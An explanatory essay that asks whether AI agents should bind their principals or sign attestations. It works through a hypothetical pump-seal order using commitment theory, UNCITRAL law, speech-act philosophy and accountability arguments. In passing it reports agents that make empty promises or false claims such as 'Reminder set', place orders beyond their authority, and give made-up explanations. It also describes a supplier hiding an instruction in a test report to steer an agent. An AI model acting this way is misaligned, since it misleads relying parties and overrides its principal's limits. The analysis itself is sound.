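# Whether AI agents should be allowed to make binding commitments and attestations

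## What it means for an AI agent to bind someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying, sending or signing, without a person reviewing each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from simpler uses of a language model by a loop in which the software plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. This broad use of "principal" does not imply that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, applies to software. A relying party is anyone who acts on what the agent promises or reports, often a stranger who cannot see the agent's instructions.

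When an agent's promise isn't kept or its report turns out to be wrong, the relying party wants to know who has to fix the problem or compensate them. It may be the principal, the company that built the agent, the agent itself, or no one.

### What agents do that others rely on

Shopping is the most visible case. In October 2026 Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", which let a customer register an outside shopping agent, such as Meta's Muse, in their Walmart account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit of, say, $50 or $200. Walmart likened this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The comparison implies that the customer pays for what the agent buys. In the Muse example, the customer is the principal, Meta is the provider (the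 company that builds or operates the agent and offers it to others), and Walmart is the relying party, since it ships goods on orders that possibly no person has looked at.

Amazon has taken the opposite approach and blocked Muse in September. In early December, International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reported that Amazon still blocked third-party agents, while Walmart admitted approved ones. A retailer that blocks agents doesn't need to work out whom they bind.

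The sums involved are still small. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a "Wallet" in November that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets, but that only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. It also describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. That figure doesn't separate purchases from suggestions, although a bad order leaves somebody owing money and a bad suggestion does not.

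The amounts are larger in deals between businesses. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers in volumes no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-agent company Lio, claimed on a podcast of the investment firm a16z that large firms never used to negotiate purchases under $50,000 and that Lio's agents now do it for them, according to 鲍's summary, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. By this account, customers first have a person approve each round of bargaining, then let the agents settle purchases alone, starting with thousands of dollars and later tens or hundreds of thousands.

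Keil is selling the product, so Keil's claims deserve some skepticism. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups up to mid-2026, found that companies were more cautious and mostly confined their outward-facing agents to narrow jobs such as extracting information from documents or answering customer queries.

### An order for pump seals

In a hypothetical case only slightly ahead of ordinary practice, a manufacturer of industrial pumps puts an AI agent in charge of buying parts. The agent orders 2,000 pump seals from a supplier for $40,000. When the seals arrive, it signs a statement in the manufacturer's name that the batch passed inspection. That statement makes the supplier's invoice due. A water company that later buys the finished pumps keeps a copy of the statement on file and installs the pumps without further tests. No person at the manufacturer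 read the order or the statement before the agent sent it.

The order is a commitment: an undertaking to do something in the future, owed by one party to another. Computer scientists who study software agents have long broken commitments into parts, and Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write one as

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

which reads: debtor x owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless released by ρ. Filled in for the seals, with an invented payment term, it looks like this.

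| Part | In the order for seals |
|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | The manufacturer |
| Creditor (y) | The supplier |
| Action (α) | Pay $40,000 |
| Condition (φ) | The supplier has delivered 2,000 seals that meet the specification |
| Window (δ) | 30 days from delivery |
| Release (ρ) | The supplier waives the debt, or both sides call off the order |

The supplier has a reciprocal commitment to deliver. Each part of a commitment is necessary, because without a time window it can never be late, and without a debtor the supplier has nobody to pursue.

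The first row of the table is the difficult one, because the agent sent the order but the manufacturer is listed as the debtor. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result in the theory of commitments that one agent cannot directly commit another. If a support chatbot writes "A colleague will call you back" but has no means of passing on the request, it has not committed any colleague to call. Likewise, the order for seals would not commit the manufacturer if only the agent's own words connected the manufacturer to it. Something else has to make the manufacturer the debtor, whether a prior grant of authority, a statute, or the rules of a marketplace that both companies joined.

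The inspection statement is an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, which others are meant to rely on and which the signer must answer for if it is false. The order commits the manufacturer to pay, and the manufacturer breaks that commitment only if it hasn't paid within 30 days, after which it can still pay late. The inspection statement is already true or false when it is signed, and nothing done later can change that. If it is false, the signer can withdraw it and compensate people, but by then the water company has already installed the pumps.

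"Passed inspection" can also be false in two ways. The seals may have failed an inspection whose result the agent misread, or there may have been no inspection, in which case the statement is false even if every seal is perfect.

Agents' promises blur this contrast somewhat. If a chatbot answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" but will not run again until the user writes, it has made what Tang and colleagues call an empty commitment, a promise that nothing in its tools or setup could carry out. Such a promise is defective from the start, as a false statement is. They distinguish it from a broken promise, where the agent could have acted but did not, and from a false action claim, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists, which amounts to a small informal attestation. All five models they tested made some promises without taking the step needed to keep them. Anyone who can see how an agent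 is configured can catch an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it, but the supplier of the seals cannot, because it sees only the order.

### Attestation in the computing sense

In computing, "attestation" has a different meaning. It is evidence, usually cryptographic, of what software or hardware is running. The two senses are easily confused because both appear in discussions of trustworthy agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, describes a simple check of this kind in a simulated system. Just before a request reaches the agent's model, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the agent's standing instructions) with the values recorded when the agent was set up. If anything differs, the monitor refuses the request. A fuller version, remote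 attestation, would also measure the program files and the host machine, and would let an outside party check the measurements before trusting the agent.

Technical and legal attestations are useful for nearly opposite reasons. Reid and colleagues define a technical attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without trusting the issuer's word. A legal attestation is useful because somebody has given their word and will be held responsible for it. Remote attestation could show the water company that the manufacturer's approved purchasing software was running with its approved instructions when the statement was sent, which would help rule out tampering. It would not show whether anyone tested the seals or who pays if they leak.

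### What makes an act binding

An act is binding when someone can enforce its consequences against an identified party. There can be an identified party without an enforceable consequence, or the reverse, and the Model Law on Automated Contracting treats the two separately. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law drafted it as a model statute for countries to adopt (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law applies to any computer system that can carry out actions without necessary review by a natural person, which is much the same as what American statutes call an "electronic agent". It attributes the system's actions to a person, never to the system itself. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure for attribution, that person is whoever uses the system for the purpose in question. Other law determines what that person owes.

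*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) holds that for every act of an agent, the law must be able to identify the legal person for whom the agent acts, that person's authority to do the act (including any authority delegated to the agent), that person's legal capacity, and the rights and obligations that follow. For the seals, identifying the legal person looks easy because the manufacturer's name is on the order. Authority is harder to establish because a supplier dealing with software has little way of knowing what the manufacturer has allowed.

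An agent can also bind its principal to something it was not authorised to do. Reid and colleagues list "unsanctioned transactions" among the ways agent systems fail. In these, an agent makes a binding commitment to another organisation beyond its current authority, often because the system checked that authority only when the task began. Suppose the manufacturer cuts its agent's spending limit to $25,000 at noon, and five minutes later the agent places the $40,000 order under the limit it loaded that morning. The manufacturer may have to pay for the order even though it did not want it. One remedy they describe is a cancellation window, a short period in which the principal can reverse a commitment before it becomes enforceable.

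### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether agents should be allowed to do such things tend to slide between three questions:

1. May the agent's act bind its principal? If the agent orders the seals, does the manufacturer owe $40,000?
2. May the agent certify a fact in its principal's name? Can its signature stand under the statement that the batch passed inspection?
3. May the agent itself be the party bound, so that the supplier or the water company has a claim against the agent?

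In each of them, "may" can refer to what the law now permits or to what it should permit, and settling one question does not settle the other.

Holding the manufacturer to the order can be justified without a theory of the agent's mind, because the manufacturer chose the software, put it to work and profits from it, while the supplier could not inspect it. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces, and describes such systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". If the order was a mistake, the maximum loss is known and the manufacturer has the money to cover it.

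Someone can accept all of this and still refuse to let the agent sign the inspection statement. An order does its job as long as somebody pays. The water company also needs the inspection statement to show that a competent person examined the seals and would have refused to sign if they had failed. The manufacturer may have to pay for a flooded pumping station afterwards, but that liability does not ensure that anyone inspected the seals. The Linux kernel project makes a roughly similar distinction by letting contributors use AI tools to write code but allowing only a human to sign it off.

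UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law counts any statement or declaration made in performing a contract as an "action", alongside offers and acceptances, so the agent's statement to the supplier would be attributable to the manufacturer just as the order is. Under the Model Law, a court cannot disregard the statement solely because no human reviewed it, but other laws or the purchase contract can still require a human inspector.

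The same manufacturer could also reasonably do the opposite and let its agent certify but not buy. If inspecting a seal means measuring it against a tolerance, a camera and a program might do this more consistently than a person at the end of a shift. The company might still want a finance director to decide on every $40,000 purchase, because the decision depends on cash and forecasts.

Binding the agent itself is a much larger step. AI agents are not legal persons under existing law, and Reid and colleagues point out that their identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. The case for binding them anyway rests partly on doubts that binding the principal will always be enough. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a company with AI agents and leaves them to run without oversight, and notes that it could be hard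 to hold the founder liable for what they do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law needs both "thin identity", which ties an agent's acts to a human, and "thick identity", which identifies the agent as an agent. It proposes the "A-corp", a legal entity with fictional personhood built for the purpose.

A person may therefore think the manufacturer should be bound by the order and still find the A-corp absurd, or may favour the A-corp because some agents will have no solvent manufacturer behind them. The supplier wants to be paid for the 2,000 seals, and a judgment against software that owns nothing would not achieve that. Anyone who wants the agent to be the debtor therefore has to explain where the $40,000 would come from.

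## Whether a machine can promise or assert anything

The supplier read one of the agent's messages as a promise to pay, and the water company read another as a statement of fact. Some philosophers hold that only a speaker with beliefs and intentions can promise or assert, and they would deny that the agent did either. No person at the manufacturer read the messages, so on this view perhaps nobody promised or asserted anything.

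The dispute belongs to speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking. J. L. Austin, who founded it, called acts such as promising, asserting and warning "illocutionary acts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains. The sentence "I'll pay you in 30 days" can be a promise, a prediction or a line in a play. Something other than the words must make the difference, and the dispute is over whether a machine can supply it.

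### Searle's conditions for a promise

The philosopher John Searle gave nine conditions for a sincere promise in his 1969 book *Speech Acts*. Ogleznev's *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (2019) sets out and criticises them. Several concern the setting more than the speaker. The two sides must be able to communicate, the hearer must want the promised act, it must not be obvious that the act would happen anyway, and the words must conventionally make a promise. The order for seals easily meets these conditions, except possibly the first. According to Sacramento State's summary, *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, normal communication also requires the parties to be conscious. Taken literally, that would make a purchase order depend on whether the software is conscious, which nobody knows how to establish.

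Searle also requires a promise to be about the speaker's own future act, which matches the rule that one agent cannot directly commit another. Under the order, the manufacturer will pay, so the order does not count as the agent's own promise, but it could count as the manufacturer's promise, sent through the agent.

Agents make promises about their own acts, such as "I'll send the inspection report tomorrow", and for these it matters whether the agent is able to do what it promises. Ability isn't listed separately among Searle's nine conditions, but Tang and colleagues read him as holding that every promise presupposes it. They call promises that fail this requirement empty commitments, and an engineer can sometimes fix the problem by adding a missing tool, such as a scheduler. Ability is probably the easiest of Searle's requirements to check in a machine, and easier to check in a machine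 than in a person.

The intention condition is harder for a machine to meet. A sincere promisor intends to do what they promise. A con artist who borrows money with no plan to repay it lacks that intention, but Searle held that "insincere promises are promises nonetheless". To include them, he loosened the condition so that the speaker need only intend that the words will make them responsible for intending to do the act. This helps the machine a little, because the agent need not have meant to see the seals paid for. But it must still intend its words to create an obligation and the hearer to recognise this.

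Ogleznev rejects the looser condition because it no longer separates sincere promises from insincere ones, and because Searle doesn't explain how being responsible for an intention relates to being under an obligation. Ogleznev concludes that a promise made without the intention to perform is not a promise. On this view, an agent without intentions would never promise anything. The con artist wouldn't have promised to repay the loan either, but a court would still order repayment.

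For Searle, the point of a promise is to undertake an obligation. The promisor owes the act to a particular person, so only that person, or someone with authority to do so, can release the promisor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether six AI models keep track of who can release a promise in a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, the assistant tells Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. Somebody then cancels the request, and later the agenda becomes final.

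OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it said not to bother, compared with 17% when nobody had cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69% of runs it went ahead after Alice herself had cancelled, and the transcripts show it acknowledging the cancellation, then losing track of it a few turns later. When given a paragraph of instructions on who may cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with Alice almost every time. The same instructions helped the smaller models little, but four of the five models that kept a written ledger of their commitments stopped carrying out cancelled promises.

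So agents can behave much more like competent promisors if someone gives them a rule and a record. Companies manage their debts in much the same way, and people don't usually ask whether the accounts department intends each payment. But the experiment doesn't show that any model meant to place itself under an obligation, which Searle's condition requires.

Some engineers avoid the problem by using a weaker definition of a promise. In Promise Theory, a framework for describing how people and machines cooperate, a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody, according to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026). Machines can make promises of this kind, but a supplier would gain little from one because it gives no claim to payment. Obligations arise only when the parties combine such promises into a contract and sign it.

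### Four accounts of assertion

An assertion doesn't require the speaker to do anything later, so it might be easier for a machine to make than a promise, depending on what an assertion is. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) sort theories of assertion into four families, and whether the agent's statement that the seals passed inspection counts as an assertion depends on which family is right.

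| What makes an utterance an assertion | Did the agent assert that the seals passed? |
|---|---|
| Its effects on hearers | Yes: the water company believed it and skipped further tests |
| Its causes in the speaker, such as a belief and an intention to share it | No, unless some internal states of the model count as beliefs and intentions |
| The norms that govern it, such as "say only what you know" | Yes, if norms can apply to a speaker that loses nothing by breaking them |
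| The responsibility the speaker takes on for its truth | Partly: the agent can retract the statement, but it cannot compensate anyone |

The effects account seems too broad on its own, since a talking clock also changes what people believe. A stricter version requires the utterance to have the function of informing people. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that many chatbot outputs have this function, because developers train the models to be informative and people keep using them for that reason.

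Accounts that define assertion by its causes are the hardest for machines to satisfy. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the concept of assertion depends on deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Paul Grice's account is stricter. The speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

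Williams and Bayne reply that models may have at least part of what these accounts require. They cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that track whether a sentence is true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false sentences as true and true ones as false. A state that tracks truth and also affects what the model does has some of the role of a belief. The evidence for anything like an intention is thinner, and neither finding shows a model deciding to inform someone, such as a water company, of something.

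The disagreement over norms is about when they apply to a speaker. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has made an assertion and broken the norm that one should have grounds for what one asserts. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) think that norms of assertion apply only to a speaker whom listeners can sanction. According to Williams and Bayne, they take this to require that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since people can track a model's accuracy and training on human ratings changes how it answers. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that any current chatbot meets the third, which would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

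They give the example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. It responds to criticism, but the complaints don't harm it, which supports their claim that correcting a thing differs from sanctioning it. It is more doubtful that assertion itself requires sanctions, because someone who no longer cares about their reputation can still tell a neighbour that the road is closed.

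Marsili's *The definition of assertion* examines the influential view that to assert something is to commit oneself to its truth. In John MacFarlane's version, the speaker commits to withdrawing the claim if someone shows it to be untrue. Chatbots can often withdraw a claim in this way, and can also defend or explain it. If responsibility also means paying for damage caused by a false claim, such as a flooded pumping station, only the manufacturer can take it on. In a talk on machine communication, Marsili argued that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people are inclined both to say that machines make assertions and to deny it.

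Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories are too human-centred, and predict that philosophers could abstract a notion of assertion from them that fits machines. They didn't attempt this themselves. Williams and Bayne object that a revised theory would have to be better than its rivals for reasons other than giving the desired answer about AI.

### The father and the flour

The order for seals made sense as the manufacturer's promise but not as the agent's. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013) gives a general account of such cases. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. If the shopkeeper puts the flour on account, the father owes the money.

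Nickel calls this proxy speech. A machine can compose an original message while law or convention makes a separate person or company responsible for it. For the seals, the manufacturer is the father, the agent is the daughter and the supplier is the shopkeeper. The supplier can then have a genuine promise from a company that has money, whatever is happening inside the software. Even Butlin and Viebahn, who doubt that current chatbots can assert anything themselves, accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions.

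Promise Theory lets a company commit itself through software, but it counts against software that claims authority nobody gave it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theory's central rule, which is that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another, because no agent controls what another does. But the theory also allows conditional promises, in which one party's promise depends on another's. A manufacturer could promise suppliers in advance that it will honour any order its agent sends within a stated limit. The agent's message would then only trigger the manufacturer's own promise.

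One of Williams and Bayne's two objections to the proxy view is that in a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, there is no obvious principal for whom the chatbot speaks. Nobody at the company that built it chose the words, and neither did the user. This matters much less for a purchasing agent that a particular manufacturer set up to buy on its behalf. Williams and Bayne accept that a principal is easier to identify when an organisation endorses its system's output in advance, as a police department might with automated traffic fines.

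Their other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even then. Some proxies only read out a script, and the words belong to whoever wrote it, while others have discretion to speak for the principal and seem to make their own assertions about what the principal thinks. An advanced chatbot is more than a script reader because it can choose the wording, answer a challenge and change its reply. But if it is the second kind of proxy, it needs the understanding and intentions that the proxy view was meant to make unnecessary.

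This is a good objection to proxy speech as a description of what chatbots do. The purchasing agent may have chosen the supplier, quantity and price, so it would be odd to say it merely passed on the manufacturer's words. But the objection is weaker against holding the manufacturer responsible for the order. If the girl picks an expensive brand of flour without asking, she has used some judgment, and the father can still be the one who pays.

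*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different worry, that naming an owner doesn't fill the responsibility gap because people assign the rights and duties of conversation to whoever is speaking to them. A customer may feel that the chatbot itself owes them an explanation, which could matter in a long exchange about a complaint. A supplier with an unpaid invoice has less reason to mind if someone other than the chatbot pays it.

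### Lesser relatives of assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day comes close to asserting something, but only partly understands the words and what the listener knows. Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to look for the exact day on which such a child starts to assert, or the exact step at which a child becomes a walker. Chatbots likewise have some of the relevant abilities, but only partially. The evidence that models reason poorly about other people's minds came from systems available by 2024, so it is a poor guide to how developed those abilities are now.

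Green and Michel object that promising and asserting don't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne have the better account of how children learn to speak, but a graded ability to promise is awkward for anyone writing a contract. The supplier either has a claim to $40,000 or it doesn't, and it would be strange to award it part of the sum because the agent was partly capable of promising.

Freiman and Miller call a machine's output "quasi-testimony" when its designers made it resemble a person's testimony and it conforms to a similar standard of accuracy. They compare two identical airport announcements, one read by an employee and one generated by a computer. Passengers learn the new gate number from either. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, concedes that this weakens the usual objections. The objection that a computer lacks beliefs, and so cannot assert,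 may only be about what the word "assert" means. It doesn't show that the passengers learned about their gate in an inferior way.

Almotahari nonetheless thinks there is a deeper difference. When people ordinarily tell each other things, they consider the listener's purpose and try to get things right for the listener, an attitude Almotahari calls "discursive respect". In a joint activity, anyone who receives this respect ought to return it. Walking away while a person is halfway through an answer calls for an apology, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering does not. Almotahari infers that the chatbot never had discursive respect for the user, and therefore cannot assert.

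The argument depends heavily on the intuition about the browser tab. Someone who thinks models might have interests could reject that intuition, and Almotahari allows that a model vulnerable to the right kind of harm would be capable of cooperative speech. Even if the argument succeeds, people could still rely on what a model says. Almotahari suggests that they may learn from a language model as they learn from a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call. The water company could reasonably rely on a pressure gauge, even though a gauge cannot respect anyone, as long as the company knew how often the gauge was wrong.

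*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who treat AI outputs as testimony in one domain need a principled reason to dismiss them in another. The paper is about what models report about their inner states, but similar reasoning applies to a manufacturer that presents its agent's statement as an assurance when selling pumps, then calls it raw software output when the pumps leak.

### What the law can do without an answer

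A court can decide whether the manufacturer owes $40,000 without deciding whether the agent had intentions. It can treat the agent's words as the manufacturer's, as UNCITRAL's Model Law does, and give them the same effect as an employee's email. If the debt depended on the agent's state of mind, a manufacturer could keep the orders that turned out well and escape the others by arguing that its software never intended anything.

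A positive answer wouldn't settle the matter either. An eight-year-old can sincerely promise to repay a large loan, but courts would generally refuse to hold her to it because the law protects her from the consequences.

The same words can also commit a speaker to different things in different communities. Ogleznev cites research by the linguist Inge Egner on Koma culture in rural Ghana, where a guest may say "I will come to the ceremony" to show that they care about the relationship, and both sides understand that this binds nobody. People have no similarly settled understanding of what an AI agent's "I'll take care of it" means, so a legislature or a marketplace could reasonably set a default and require companies to tell customers about it.

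The philosophical question matters more for the inspection statement. If the water company needs only accurate information, the manufacturer could offer the agent's output as an instrument reading, with a known error rate and a record of how the agent took the measurements. If the water company also wants someone to vouch for the seals, the manufacturer needs to find a person to do it.

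## The argument that only those who can be held accountable should certify

The view that a person has to vouch for the seals usually rests on a short argument:

1. An attestation is worth relying on because someone answers for it if it is false.
2. An AI agent cannot answer for anything.
3. Therefore an AI agent should not attest.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, which require only that someone be held accountable. That could be the manufacturer. To rule out the agent's signature, the argument needs the stronger premise that the signer personally must be held accountable, which is harder to defend. The argument also assumes that accountability is the only good reason to rely on a statement. People can also have good reason to rely on one because they know its source is almost always right, or because they can check it in a few seconds.

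### The IBM slide

The best-known version of the argument is a page of training material attributed to IBM and dated 1979. According to the page, a computer can never be held accountable and for that reason "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collects the evidence for the page's origin. The Twitter user @bumblebike posted a photograph of it in February 2017 and confirmed that it came from internal IBM training. By one account, the page turned up in somebody's father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, but branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

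The evidence is therefore one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. An article on IBM's website, Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, quotes the line and credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but it probably repeats the attribution already circulating online. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". The page is probably genuine, but nobody has shown that it was ever IBM policy.

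The slogan is also about decisions, not attestations, and its reasoning has the same flaw. Its conclusion follows only if nobody except the maker of a decision can be held accountable for it. But a manager who sets a program to reorder stock every Friday is still accountable for the stock.

### The parts of accountability

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relation between anyone who acts and a "forum" that can ask them for information, discuss their answer and sanction them, and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's example of accountability is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, which in 1215 set up a body of 25 barons to watch over the king of England. Any four of them could complain to the king and claim immediate redress, and the 25 could enforce the charter "with all their might".

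Other definitions of accountability require less. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, requires only an obligation to give an account to a forum that can question and evaluate what someone did. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates being answerable, which means owing people one's reasons, from being blameworthy, which applies only to someone who can neither justify nor excuse what they did. An inspector who passed bad seals because of a hidden defect in the gauge could give a complete and honest answer and deserve no blame, but that answer would not repair the water company's flooded pumping station.

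It helps to divide accountability more finely and ask what each part does for the water company.

| Part of accountability | What it gives the water company | Does the manufacturer's agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | A way to learn what went wrong and which other batches are suspect | Partly: it can produce an explanation, which may not be the true one |
| Being open to penalty | Grounds to think the signer had something to lose | Doubtful: people can switch it off or retrain it, but it may lose nothing by this |
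| Being able to pay | Money for repairs | No |
| Changing conduct under threat of penalty | A signer who inspects before signing | Doubtful, though people can change its conduct by other means |
| Having someone else who answers | A party to question and sue | Yes, if a law or contract makes the manufacturer answer |

The agent's ability to give reasons is easy to overrate. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of agent systems, Dykstra (2026) warns that a model's explanation may be incomplete, or may be made up afterwards and not match what caused the output. Models also sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds, whereas people hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read. A log of the measurements would be more useful to the water company than the agent's account of them.

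*No One to Blame* (2026), which quotes AI engineers and researchers, argues that accountability is incomplete when directed at an actor that cannot "understand, experience, or internalize consequences". Saying that an AI cannot understand consequences may be too strong, since a language model can describe the consequences of a leaking seal quite well. It is more defensible to say that nobody has shown that those consequences matter to the model. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer illustrates the difference, because it recalibrates after complaints but isn't harmed by them.

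But the threat of a penalty is only a means of getting better conduct. For Kun, the real goal of accountability is to steer future behaviour, so the process should end in updates to the AI. If the agent signs for an inspection that never took place, its provider can retrain it, or block it from signing until a measurement file exists. That could work better than frightening one inspector, because it changes every copy of the agent. However, the provider needs a reason to make these changes, and the threat of being penalised itself would give it one.

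Dykstra points out that a human colleague bears responsibility by default. A person who signs off on a change can be questioned, can testify and has professional and legal duties. An agent's "approval" makes no one responsible unless the people who design the surrounding system assign responsibility. So an agent cannot answer for its approval without such arrangements, but people can put them in place.

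### What the relying party needs

Accountability makes an attestation worth relying on in at least two ways. If the statement is false, the relying party may recover its loss. The prospect of having to pay also makes the statement more likely to be true.

The second effect depends on whether inspecting costs less than risking the penalty. Suppose that inspecting a batch costs $600 and that one false statement in ten is discovered. Skipping the inspection saves $600 but costs, on average, a tenth of the penalty, so inspecting is cheaper only if the penalty is above $6,000. The water company can't watch the inspection, but if it knows the penalty is $50,000, it can infer that skipping would be foolish.

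Neither effect requires the signer to be the one who pays. Compensation requires a payer with money. The incentive must reach whoever controls whether the inspection takes place, which for the agent means the people who choose it, equip it and set its rules. The stronger premise, that the signer must personally be held accountable, therefore needs further support. One possible reason is that the relying party wants a particular person's judgement, as a patient may want a surgeon's own opinion.

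### Corporations, scales and a penniless notary

Corporations are a counterexample to the idea that an attester must be able to suffer. They feel nothing, yet they routinely sign warranties and safety declarations. They can pay, their employees can explain what happened, and fines give their managers a reason to change things. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a corporation always has people inside it, but an AI agent that a manufacturer puts to work has people behind it too.

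Corporations also show how accountability can disappear among many people. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, retells Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel on March 6, 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individuals who were seriously enough at fault. In another of Pettit's cases, a three-person committee will cut employees' pay to fund safety measures only if it approves three conditions. Each member rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes ahead, although all three members oppose it. A false inspection statement could arise in much the same way if one program photographs the seals, another reads the images and a manager sets the tolerance, and each does its part acceptably.

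Customers can rely on a shop's certified weighing machine, even though it can't give reasons or fear a penalty, because somebody tested it against known weights and somebody is responsible if it is wrong. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* describes how people usually divide this responsibility. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. It's natural to say that the machine only gives a reading and that the inspector who certified it made the attestation.

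An AI agent could have a similar status, but it is harder to certify. A scale does one job, and its past errors are a good guide to its future ones. Unlike a scale, an agent reads text written by strangers, and Dykstra notes that anyone who can influence its inputs may be able to steer it. For example, a dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in a test report telling the agent to pass the batch.

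Suppose an honest notary has no savings, property or insurance. Someone harmed by a false certificate could not recover much, but people may still reasonably trust the notary's certificates, because the notary could lose a licence or go to prison, and a thoroughly honest notary would check identities even without those threats. So ability to pay matters for compensation but isn't necessary for reliability. An AI agent may likewise be reliable without fearing penalties. Penalties still help strangers, who cannot see which notaries are honest, so a stranger who relies on an agent that faces no penalties needs some other evidence that it is reliable.

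### An accurate agent with nobody behind it

Suppose an anonymous program judges seals from photographs and is wrong about one batch in 1,000. A human inspector is wrong about one in 50 but has insurance that covers 80% of any loss. The water company's average uncompensated loss per batch is

q × (1 − r) × L

where q is the chance that the statement is false, r is the share of the loss it can recover, and L is the damage from a false statement. If L is $500,000, the inspector costs it 0.02 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $2,000 per batch, and the program costs it 0.001 × $500,000 = $500. Counting the insurer's share as well makes the inspector look worse still, at $10,000.

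On these figures the water company should prefer the program, which contradicts the claim that an attestation is worth relying on only if someone is accountable for it. Several things could reverse the result. A small company that would not survive a single $500,000 loss might sensibly choose the insured inspector despite the worse average. If hundreds of companies use the same program, its mistakes may all happen at the same time. Nobody has a duty to notice if a new seal material raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20.

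Someone also has to measure the error rate. If a testing laboratory measured it, the laboratory has made an attestation of its own, and the water company is relying on that. Accountability then applies to the overall error rate instead of to each statement. Without a laboratory, the company would need its own long record of the program's successes and failures, which would be hard to get for rare and expensive accidents.

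*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold an AI agent or an associated party, such as "its owner if one can be found", accountable whenever the agent could cause significant harm. Such accountability seems right for an agent that certifies pump seals but would be excessive for one that estimates when a parcel will arrive.

### Claims that are cheap to check

If an agent reports that 8,633 equals 89 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is honest or insured, or who runs it. The same is true of a long mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can check. A program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author or even know who wrote it.

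The reader still needs a sound checker and the right theorem. A valid proof that a control program never lets pressure exceed 10 bar doesn't help if the pipe bursts at 8. Someone has to compare the formal statement with what the reader wanted to know, which can require expertise even when checking the proof takes a second. The technical attestations that Reid and colleagues describe, such as claims about which model version an agent runs or what permissions it has, can also be checked, and they are closer to the ordinary work of agents than proofs are.

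So when checking a claim costs less than the loss a relying party would otherwise expect, q × L, the party should check the claim itself and needs no accountable signer. Most commercial attestations exist because checking is expensive. The water company could measure all 2,000 seals again, but it would then pay for the inspection twice.

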